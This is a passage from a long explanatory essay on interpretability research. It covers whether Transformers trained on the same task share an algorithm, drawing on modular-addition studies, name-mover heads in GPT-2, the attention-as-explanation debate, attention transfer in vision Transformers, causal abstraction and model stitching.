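(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

Every neuron in the cluster then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, and the pairs form a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, the separate coordinates of a and b, and the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

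Networks can learn either shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a network that had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side, and it produced a torus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports independent phases for the two inputs in a two-layer network.

The theorem rules out the Clock's representation only because it assumes that the neurons follow the formula. The Clock needs products of the two inputs' coordinates, which a sum of a function of a and a function of b cannot provide. Whether a trained model uses the Clock therefore depends on how closely its neurons follow the formula. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in learned-attention models also contained a term that depends on a + b, which requires such products. They concluded that attention was acting as a non-linearity too weak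 for all the neurons to learn that term.

### Results from many runs

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 one-layer models of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. When a neuron's phases are equal, its strongest response comes from two equal inputs. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is close to zero when two sets of results have the same distribution:

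| Designs compared | MMD |
|---|---|
| **Constant and learned attention** | 0.034 |
| **Constant attention and summed embeddings** | 0.097 |
| **Learned attention and summed embeddings** | 0.124 |
| **Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings** | 0.172 |
| **Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings** | 0.199 |

The two kinds of attention were the most similar, although the difference between them was statistically significant. These values come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives 0.024 for the first comparison.

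Deeper networks were checked by counting the holes in each representation, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop and a torus has two. The first layer's representation was usually a disc with either kind of attention, and the proportions of discs and circles in later layers were nearly the same for both kinds.

Results on the older measures are more mixed. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated them for their own models, using every combination of a, b and c, the MMD between constant and learned attention was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They label the second difference "very strong" in their table, but conclude in the text that the models are "very close to each other under all metrics". The values for individual models overlapped, so neither measure could reliably identify which kind of attention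 a model had. But the two groups of models clearly differed in how their scores responded to changes in the inputs.

The new runs also used different training settings from those of Zhong and colleagues, including much weaker weight decay. Learned attention often produced a disc in these runs, but that frequency may not hold under the original settings. The evidence from the original models comes from only one model of each kind.

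### If both models have a disc, why do their scores differ?

A network that uses only the disc should have scores that depend on the distance between the inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons in such a network combine. The paper studies networks without attention that received the sum of the two embeddings. Each neuron had one frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice the phase of its input weights. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled out.

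The calculation is simplest if each neuron squares its input, as in the theoretical part of that paper. Squaring the neuron's two waves, multiplying by the output wave cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases φ gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Pizza's score with the distance factor squared, so the disc naturally produces the Pizza signature. If the learned-attention model's neurons also form a disc, its distance irrelevance of 0.85 is puzzling.

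The small part of the variation outside the disc might explain it. Suppose the two phases of every neuron in a cluster differ by 11.5°, about two places on a circle of 59. By the formula above, the disc then accounts for 99% of the variation. But for the most nearly opposite inputs, the disc part almost disappears, and the remainder is about four times as large as the disc part. The network could use this remainder for exactly the pairs that the Pizza handles badly, as the network with side-by-side embeddings must when it works from a torus. The few neurons that respond to a + b could also help.

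Zhong and colleagues' experiments with isolated circles fit this explanation. With one circle left, the constant-attention model's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the learned-attention model's accuracy didn't depend on distance. Researchers could test the explanation by removing everything outside the disc from the learned-attention model. If the model then failed on nearly opposite pairs, the last 1% of the variation would be an important part of its algorithm.

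### How finely should an algorithm be described?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same models at different levels of detail:

| What is described | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall strategy** | Combines several frequencies | Combines several frequencies |
| **First-layer neurons** | Mostly a disc | Mostly a disc |
| **Score of the correct answer** | Depends strongly on distance | Depends weakly on distance |
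| **Attention layer** | Adds the two vectors | Can weight them by content |

The models match in the first two rows and differ in the last two. McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues distinguish the operations that transform each circle. Both definitions are reasonable, and which one is more useful depends on the purpose. To predict which sums a damaged or partly trained model will get wrong, a researcher needs to know whether it has the Pizza's weakness with opposite inputs. But the same explanation of what a first-layer neuron represents may work for both models.

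A researcher who uses a similarity score still has to decide how high a score counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva compared models with hard-coded sorting and counting procedures, using a score on which 1 means that the models' hidden vectors can't be used to distinguish two procedures. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 with one another on average, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. The gap clearly separates the two families, but it doesn't settle whether the different sorting procedures count as the same algorithm.

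The two groups also disagree about what counts as evidence. Zhong and colleagues emphasized the scores because different neurons can produce the same distance factor. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasized the geometry of the neurons and interpreted the older measures as indirect signs of whether the two phases match. Each kind of evidence leaves out part of the computation, since the scores don't show which intermediate quantities produced them and the geometry of a first layer doesn't show how later weights use it.

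Researchers in 2026 still use both interpretations. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, cites the Clock and Pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve the same task, then cites the work that unifies the two. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, calls the Clock and Pizza qualitatively different mechanisms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds a multilingual version of the task and describes the standard Transformer's method as the Clock, without the qualification that the newer geometric evidence would suggest.

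### What the difference in attention tells us

The constant-attention model uses the same attention map for every sum, while the learned-attention model can change its map with the inputs. The models therefore differ at every level of description that includes the attention layer. But this doesn't show that their overall strategies differ, because both can combine the same kinds of waves in their later layers.

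The size of the difference wouldn't show whether the algorithms differ either. With only two tokens, the JSD between an even row and any other row is at most 0.31 bits. A learned-attention model could be the same distance from even attention either because it multiplies the inputs, as the Clock requires, or because it has uneven weights that the later layers compensate for, as the value vectors do in bracket matching.

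The attention-rate experiments are better evidence that attention affects the algorithm, because Zhong and colleagues changed the attention directly and saw the scores change. But they varied it during training, so the other weights could adapt too. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) similarly replaces learned attention with uniform attention, to test whether content-dependent attention is unnecessary for modular addition and only delays generalization.

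The wide model with learned attention and a Pizza signature would be worth examining further. If its attention were nearly even, the model would have learned to do what the constant-attention model was forced to do. If its attention varied strongly with the inputs, the same signature would have appeared with very different attention maps, and researchers could test whether that variation contributed to the answer.

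## Do matching attention patterns mean matching computation?

Two heads can have identical attention maps and do opposite things, because a map doesn't determine what a head copies or how it writes the result. Take a text of two tokens, "Mary" and "John", and suppose that heads A and B both have the row (0.8, 0.2) for "John". Suppose also that the residual stream has two entries, the first of which raises the model's score for predicting "Mary" next, while the second does the same for "John". Head A's value-output path turns "Mary" into (1, 0) and "John" into (0, 1). Head B uses the same matrix with every sign reversed. The two heads write:

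A: 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

B: 0.8 × (−1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −1) = (−0.8, −0.2)

If "Mary" and "John" started out equally likely, head A would make "Mary" the more likely of the two, by 65% to 35%, and head B would favor "John" by the same margin. If both heads were in the same layer, their outputs would cancel out. Yet the JSD, squared distance and Aitchison distance between their attention patterns are all 0, and the cosine similarity is 1. Weighting the attention by the size of the vector each head writes, as Maiorca and colleagues do, wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the two vectors are equally long.

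Elhage and colleagues note that some heads in trained models attend mainly to the current token and have value-output matrices that largely reverse the vectors they read. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. Two current-token heads in different models could therefore have closely matching attention patterns even though one erases information that the other strengthens.

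### Name movers and negative name movers

The best-known real case comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model predicts "Mary" as the missing last word of a sentence in which John gives something to someone. This is the task that He and colleagues later used to compare seeds. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

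To find the heads that directly affect the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the prediction, one head at a time, with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". These "name mover" heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. For two other heads, the replacement increased the preference for "Mary", so these heads normally make the right answer less likely.

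Wang and colleagues then tested the value-output paths separately from the attention. They fed each head the vector of a single name, as if it had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two opposing heads, they first reversed the sign of the value-output matrix, and the name was then in the top five 98% of the time. They called these heads "negative name movers" and reported that the heads share the other properties of name movers, including attention to the correct name.

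One name mover and one negative name mover are in the same layer. If a second run had a similar pair, a best-match comparison on these sentences could match a head that promotes the answer with one that suppresses it.

However, the resemblance may be limited to sentences like these. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the negative heads on ordinary web text and found that when the model is about to repeat an earlier token, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. A stripped-down version of the head that could do only this kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

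In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" too. On text without names, the two kinds of head would probably attend to different tokens. Comparing the heads on varied text is therefore more likely to distinguish them than comparing them on a narrow task, but it would still distinguish them only by where they attend.

Some evidence suggests that where a head attends and what it copies tend to go together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues approximated a layer of an 18-layer Transformer with 100,000 learned features, each of which carried one kind of information and moved it with its own blend of the layer's attention maps. When they learned the features without regard to how attention would move them, the features became much harder to interpret. They concluded that these two aspects of attention are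 probably coupled, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

If they are right, similar attention patterns are some evidence of similar content. But Jermyn and colleagues also found clusters of features that blend the maps in nearly the same way and so have nearly the same attention pattern. The features in such a cluster can differ only in the information they move.

### The debate over attention as explanation

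Researchers had already debated what attention weights reveal, mostly using LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. In the models they debated, two LSTMs read the text in opposite directions, and a single row of attention weights then averaged their states to produce an answer. Researchers often presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the answer.

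In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled each row of attention weights 100 times. In another, they searched for the row that differed most from the original, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found rows close to the maximum possible JSD. For one negative film review, the original row favoured the word "waste" and the alternative favoured "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either row.

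Their explanation is that an LSTM's state at one word can also contain information about the words around it, so averaging the states in many different ways leads to the same answer. In line with this, simpler models that processed each word separately showed better agreement between attention and other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation with one such measure was about 0.65 in the simpler models and 0.37 in the LSTMs.

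In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that these alternative rows didn't come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a new row separately for each text. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, and the model reduces them to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many rows give the same result.

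Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete "adversarial" models to imitate an ordinary model's outputs while attending differently. On four datasets, these models performed about as well as the originals even though their attention differed by an average of 0.58 to 0.74 bits. This is a large difference, but less extreme than Jain and Wallace had suggested. As a baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models from different seeds. Attention hardly changed with the seed on short film-review sentences but varied considerably on hospital records of patients without diabetes.

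They then gave attention weights from the LSTMs to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The table shows the results for two datasets as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1:

| Source of the attention weights | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Even weights** | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| **Learned by the simple model** | 0.817 | 0.888 |
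| **Ordinary LSTM** | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| **Adversarial LSTM** | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTMs that supplied the weights in the last row themselves scored 0.815 and 0.905, close to the ordinary LSTMs. Their attention weights worked with their own hidden states but did worse than uniform weights in a model without those states. The ordinary LSTMs' weights were useful in both cases. The adversarial weights also did worse than the ordinary ones on a third dataset, about diabetes, but the two did equally well on a fourth, about anemia.

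How much a model's attention can change without changing its answers depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reports that it didn't produce different attention for these tasks. A difference in attention between two Transformers is therefore weaker evidence of different algorithms when the task only requires a yes-or-no answer than when it requires a specific word from the text.

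### When the output doesn't determine the attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked in *On Identifiability in Transformers* whether a Transformer head's attention weights can be worked out from its output. They call the weights "identifiable" if only one set of weights could have produced the output. Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The attention rows (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a weighted average of 1, so the head's output is the same for both, even though the JSD between the rows is 0.28 bits.

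This happens whenever there are enough tokens. A row for n tokens has n weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 fixes one of them. If the value vectors have d entries, a given output fixes at most d more. That leaves at least

n − d − 1

independent ways to change the row without affecting the output. In the example, this is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to moving weight from the two outer tokens to the middle one or back. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. The weights also have to stay positive, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so small changes are always possible.

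Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the row that has no effect on the output and calling what remains "effective attention". For both rows in the example, the effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives an output of 1. But these weights sum to 0.6, and effective weights can be negative, so JSD doesn't apply to them. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) instead proposes "efficient" attention weights, which remain a probability distribution.

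In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. Ordinary attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention. Earlier researchers had suspected that attending to this marker does nothing, much like attending to an attention sink.

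In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the earlier proof starts from the value vectors and leaves out the queries and keys. An alternative attention map matters only if the head could produce it, and short queries and keys limit which maps are possible. For example, a head whose queries and keys have 64 entries can't produce an arbitrary table of scores for 500 tokens. They found that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, but still not always unique.

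Both results concern a single text. To use the alternative weights in general, a model would need queries and keys that produced harmless differences on every text, which is a much stronger requirement. The proof therefore shows that some of the distance between two heads may not matter, but it doesn't show how much of the distance between two real training runs is harmless.

### Giving one model another model's attention

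Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed one model's attention on another to test whether that attention was useful. Li, Tian and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024). A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. Researchers usually pre-train it on a general task, such as filling in hidden patches, and then fine-tune all its weights for a specific task. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from the attention maps alone.

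They used two methods. In attention copy, a pre-trained "teacher" computes attention maps for each image, and a "student" uses them in place of its own. The student's other weights start at random and are trained to classify images, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. Both models have to run every time the student classifies an image. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and a penalty during training pushes them towards the teacher's. After training, the student can classify images without the teacher.

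The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for models with 24 layers of 16 heads. Except where the table says otherwise, the teacher had learned only to fill in hidden patches:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Training from scratch** | 83.0% |
| **Copy from an untrained teacher** | 72.7% |
| **Copy from the pre-trained teacher** | 85.1% |
| **Copy from a teacher fine-tuned on ImageNet** | 85.6% |
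| **Distillation from the pre-trained teacher** | 85.7% |
| **Fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights** | 85.7% |

Copying attention recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points that pre-training adds, and distillation recovered all of them. A student that used the untrained teacher's maps did much worse than one trained from scratch, so the benefit depends on what the teacher's attention had learned. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation did better than copying because the student could depart from the teacher's maps where they didn't suit the new task. Longer training may also have contributed, since the distilled student trained for 200 passes through the data and the copying student for 100.

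When Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's attention maps over all the heads in each layer before copying them, accuracy fell to 82.2%, below training from scratch. When they used one average set of maps for every image, accuracy was 79.7%. Averaging over heads before comparing models therefore discards much of what made these maps useful.

Copying attention also helped less in other settings. A smaller model reached 82.0% with attention copy, 82.5% when trained from scratch, and 83.4% with distillation. The large student reached 82.5% by copying from a teacher pre-trained with the MoCo v3 method, again slightly below training from scratch. On iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs unlike the teacher's training data, copying raised accuracy from 49.7% to 69.1%, but fine-tuning reached 75.9%.

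### Teachers whose attention doesn't transfer

In a larger test, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some teachers' attention makes students worse. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* tested 20 teachers from 11 model families, each with a student of the same size. Seven families helped their students under both copy and distillation. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, CLIP and BEiT v2) harmed them under both. Compared with training from scratch, the effects ranged from a gain of 13.9 percentage points to a loss of 5.1.

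The gains look much larger than those Li and colleagues reported, partly because the students trained for only 20 passes through the data. A small model trained from scratch was just 63.1% accurate at that stage, so a head start could matter a lot. The largest gain also came from a teacher that had already learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs. But short training doesn't fully explain the split between families. When Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 passes for four small teachers, the two that had helped still helped, and the other two still did harm.

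The failing teachers did contain useful knowledge. In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues started a student with some of a teacher's weights and then trained the whole student. Starting with DINOv2's attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while starting with its feed-forward weights raised it by 3.9.

The teachers in the four failing families have parts that the standard student lacks. The two kinds of DINOv2 have LayerScale, a set of learned multipliers that adjust how much each block adds to the residual stream. CLIP has an additional normalization step. BEiT v2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which, like T5's, adds a learned number to each attention score. Qin and colleagues added the missing parts to the students, with random starting values, and repeated the transfer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training the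 same kind of student from scratch:

| Teacher and method | Standard student | Student with the teacher's parts |
|---|---|---|
| **DINOv2 (small), copy** | −3.2 | +13.7 |
| **DINOv2 (small), distillation** | −1.5 | +10.2 |
| **BEiT v2 (base), copy** | −4.5 | +17.9 |
| **BEiT v2 (base), distillation** | −1.7 | +10.2 |

The loss turned into a gain for all four families. Without transfer, the added parts didn't improve the students, and they lowered the small student's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%, so the right-hand column uses a lower baseline. Distillation from DINOv2 still gained about 7 points over the standard student. For BEiT v2, adding only one of the two missing parts reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

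This is strong evidence that the usefulness of an attention map depends on the rest of the model, because Qin and colleagues changed the student's architecture and kept the teacher the same. It is less clear how the mismatch hurts the student. They argue that the teacher's maps work poorly in the student even once it has matched them. But under distillation, the standard students matched the maps almost perfectly in the first nine layers and diverged sharply in the last three, while the students with the added parts matched them throughout. Part of the failure may therefore be that the standard students never learned the later maps. However, distilling only the first nine layers of DINOv2 still lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, which suggests that even the maps a standard student can match don't suit it.

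### Two meanings of "attention copy"

The two papers describe attention copy differently. In Li and colleagues' method, the teacher processes every image and the student receives the teacher's attention maps. Qin and colleagues define attention copy as copying the teacher's attention projection weights, including the matrices that produce queries and keys, into the student and freezing them.

Copying the teacher's query and key matrices into a student doesn't copy the teacher's attention maps. Suppose these matrices leave every vector unchanged. In the teacher, the query token has the vector (3, 1) and two other tokens have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are 3 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A student that starts from random weights might represent the same two tokens as (0, 1) and (1, 0) instead. With the same frozen matrices, it would give them weights of 0.12 and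 0.88.

Elsewhere in their paper, Qin and colleagues state that under attention copy the student's maps are the teacher's "by construction". That is true if the student receives finished maps, but not if it receives frozen weights. Their results for BEiT v2 fit better with the student having received weights. Copying lowered the student's accuracy by 2.1 points with LayerScale alone, but raised it by 17.9 with LayerScale and the position bias. A position bias affects a model only by changing its attention scores, so it would have made no difference to a student that received finished maps. The students' baselines can't explain the gap, since without transfer, adding both parts lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

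If so, the extremes of +13.9 and −5.1, both from attention copy, don't measure the same thing as the 85.1% that Li and colleagues obtained. A student with frozen query and key matrices has to learn token vectors that work with them, and it may fail even if the teacher's maps would have been useful. The distillation results are easier to compare because both papers define distillation the same way. The same four families fail under distillation, but by smaller margins in the cases shown above.

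### What a student shares with its teacher

Attention transfer can produce two models that have identical attention maps but perform different tasks. In Li and colleagues' work, the pre-trained teacher had learned to fill in missing image patches, while the student, which copied the teacher's maps, learned to classify whole images. For any image, the two had the same map in every head of every layer, so any measure of attention distance between them would be zero. The student's value-output paths and feed-forward blocks started from random weights and learned something different from the teacher's.

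The student and teacher share the same attention pattern, which sets which patches each patch draws from. The gain in accuracy shows that this pattern is useful for classification as well as for filling in patches. But the copying student doesn't compute the pattern, since its own queries and keys aren't used. It learns only how to use the information that the teacher's pattern sends to each patch.

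Li and colleagues checked whether their students had rebuilt the teacher's internal representations. They used CKA to compare the students' hidden vectors with those of the fine-tuned teacher, which performs the same task. The students were about as dissimilar to it as a model trained from scratch was. When they trained a student to match the pre-trained teacher's hidden vectors, it reached 81.3%, well below the 85.7% from matching attention. So the students didn't need the teacher's vectors to benefit from its attention maps, and copying the vectors was a worse starting point for classification than copying the maps.

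They also averaged the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model, which raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.3%, so the two models must have made some different mistakes. This is weaker evidence of different algorithms, because two training runs of the same model can also make different mistakes, as van der Wal and colleagues found for language models.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a closer match in attention doesn't always go with better performance. A student that copied only the teacher's queries and learned its own keys reached 85.6%, more than one that copied the complete maps. A student that copied only the keys reached 84.4%, yet its maps were closer to the teacher's by JSD than those of the student with copied queries. This was true for all four ways of pairing heads that they tried, including one-to-one assignment, best matching and averaging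 the heads first.

They caution that these distances can miss identical computation when models divide it differently among heads. Suppose a layer needs the average of the whole image and has two heads. One model could use one head for the top half and one for the bottom, while another could use one for the left half and one for the right. If every head's values are halved, both layers write the same vector, but each head in the first model is 0.5 bits from each head in the second.

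Distillation requires more of the student than copying does, because the student must produce the attention maps with its own queries and keys. But it may still compute them differently from the teacher. In Rivière and Trott's sentences about lamb, a head that attends to the previous token and a head that attends to a helpful adjective both attend to "marinated". If the student learned one rule and the teacher used the other, their maps would match until someone changed the word order.

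These transfer experiments all use image models without a causal mask, so the accuracies may not carry over to language models. But the same reasoning applies to comparisons of positional encodings. If a researcher copied attention maps from a T5 model into a NoPE student, the student's lack of a positional encoding would no longer affect where it attends. High accuracy would show that T5's maps suit the task, but not that a NoPE model could produce them. Distillation would test more directly whether it could, and the first layer would be a particularly clear case, because a NoPE model can't use position in its attention scores there.

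## What else would show that two models share an algorithm?

Besides computing similarity scores, researchers can change something inside each model as it runs and see how its answers change. Two models that share an algorithm should respond to equivalent changes in the same way. They should also tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

### Removing matched heads

If a head in one model does the same job as its best match in another, removing either head should cause the same kind of damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two ways to remove a head. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to give later layers an unusual input.

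Removing a head can also change where later heads attend, because their queries and keys depend on what earlier heads wrote. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) avoids this by running each text through the model twice. The first run records every attention map, and the second reuses those maps with the head removed. Any remaining damage comes from losing the information the head supplied. Ordinary removal gave similar results in that paper's experiments.

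The damage from removing heads should be compared with a control, usually the removal of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated this control with different random sets of heads. In the language model OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other, but in Pythia 1B they depended heavily on which heads were chosen. The paper recommends using at least five random sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

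*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied the same removal procedure to GPT-2 small and to DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers. In both models, removing the selected heads had an effect on copying that the controls didn't reproduce, including on texts not used to select the heads. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence of a shared circuit. Any model that copies text needs some heads to do it, so finding such heads in two models is weak evidence that they copy in the same way. It would be stronger evidence if removing matched heads made both models fail on the same inputs. If removing a head does little damage, the head may be unimportant, or other heads may have compensated for its loss.

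### Swapping values to test a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a model uses a particular algorithm by changing one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities. For example, one way to add 27 and 64 is to add the ones digits, carry 1, and add it to the tens digits, which gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If we replace the carry in the first sum with "no carry" from the second, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

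To test a model, researchers find the part of its hidden vector that seems to hold the carry. They copy that part from a run on 18 + 11, which has no carry, into a run on 27 + 64 and check whether the model now outputs 81. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this an interchange intervention. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the model if every such swap has the same result in the model as in the algorithm.

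The carry may be spread over many entries of the vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation that gathers the carry into a few entries. The method swaps those entries and then reverses the rotation. A researcher could use it to test two models for the same algorithm, even if they store the carry in different places.

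Passing the test means little if the method can transform the vector in any way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted transformations can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing a sentence about Mary and John. The models couldn't do the task, but every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

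That proof no longer applies if the method is restricted to linear transformations, but the problem remains. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector with two unrelated directions. The vector's value along the first depends on whether a sum has a carry, and changing its value along the second changes the tens digit of the answer. A linear transformation can combine the two directions, so that swapping the carry changes the answer even if the model never uses the first direction to control the second.

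They found such a case in Llama-3.1-8B, which was 99.1% accurate on two-digit sums. When they deleted the two dimensions that their method had identified with the carry, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model could add almost as well without the supposed carry, though they note that it might have compensated for the loss. Researchers should therefore check both that swapping a quantity changes the answer as predicted and that deleting it lowers accuracy.

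### Joining parts of two models

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's intermediate results. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another by training a small layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the "stitching penalty", the increase in error over the intact network that supplied the later layers.

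A low penalty doesn't show that the two networks share an algorithm. For example, of the Transformers that check a list of numbers by sorting or by counting, the sorting model may already have computed the yes-or-no answer by a late layer. A connecting layer could translate that answer into a vector that makes the counting model give the same one, even though the two models computed it differently.

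Experiments suggest that this kind of translation happens. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small image-recognition networks and got high accuracy even when they fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the connecting layer produces vectors that differ from those the second network normally receives but lead to similar results.

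*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when the connecting layer learned only from the final answers, some layers scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. The connecting layer was producing vectors unlike those the second network normally receives. Training it to reproduce the second network's own vectors avoided this where a match was possible. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) extends this matching requirement to later layers, so the joined network has to reproduce the second network's internal processing as well as its answers.

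### Swapping values between models

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) combines stitching with causal abstraction. The method learns a rotation for each model, then replaces part of one model's vector with the corresponding part of the other's, changing only the part that affects the behaviour being studied. It tests the swap in both directions and reports the worse result.

Grant trained several kinds of network to read a series of items and then produce the same number of response tokens. Some were two-layer Transformers and others were GRUs, which read one token at a time and update a running state. All were more than 99.99% accurate. The GRUs and Transformers looked fairly similar under CKA, which compares hidden vectors without changing them, but swaps between the two worked poorly.

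Grant attributes this to a difference found in earlier work. The GRU keeps the count in its running state, while the Transformer recomputes it from the earlier tokens at every step. Replacing the Transformer's current vector therefore doesn't give it a new count. Here, intervention revealed a difference in algorithm that neither accuracy nor CKA had shown.

Swapping was also more demanding than stitching. Grant could stitch two GRUs together almost perfectly through a two-dimensional connection, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the whole vector, so it needs only one workable vector for each answer. In a swap, the transferred part also has to work with what remains of the original vector.

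### Comparing mistakes

Models that are equally accurate on familiar problems may fail in different ways on longer or unusual ones. Li and colleagues found this in models they trained on brackets.

To compare two models by their errors, researchers need to record which problems each gets wrong and what it answers instead. Suppose two models each fail on 400 of 1,000 long problems. If their errors were unrelated, they would fail on about 160 of the same problems. The overlap may be larger just because some problems are harder, so researchers should compare it with the overlap between two runs of the same model. Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence than shared failures, especially when there are many possible wrong answers.

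How much runs agree depends on the model and its training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measured how much predictions differed between runs. After an initial period, the runs quickly became more alike, then diverged. Larger models then slowly converged again, with the largest converging faster, but the smaller ones never did. The runs also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. A seed baseline for errors should therefore use models of the same size, at the same stage of training, on the same kinds of input.

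### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through training to see whether a model keeps the same algorithm when its heads change. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each saved at 154 points over 300 billion tokens of training.

They used four tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that a war ends after it begins. For each task, they estimated how much each connection in the model affected the answer. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every connection outside it carried signals from a misleading input.

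The abilities and the types of head that support them appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. For example, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. But individual heads didn't always keep the same role. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. Another head helped predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, it lost this role as a head in the last layer began to do the same thing. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

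To check whether the algorithm had stayed the same too, the longer version of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines the sentences about Mary and John in more detail. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers towards the other name.
3. Name movers copy that name to the output, while copy suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

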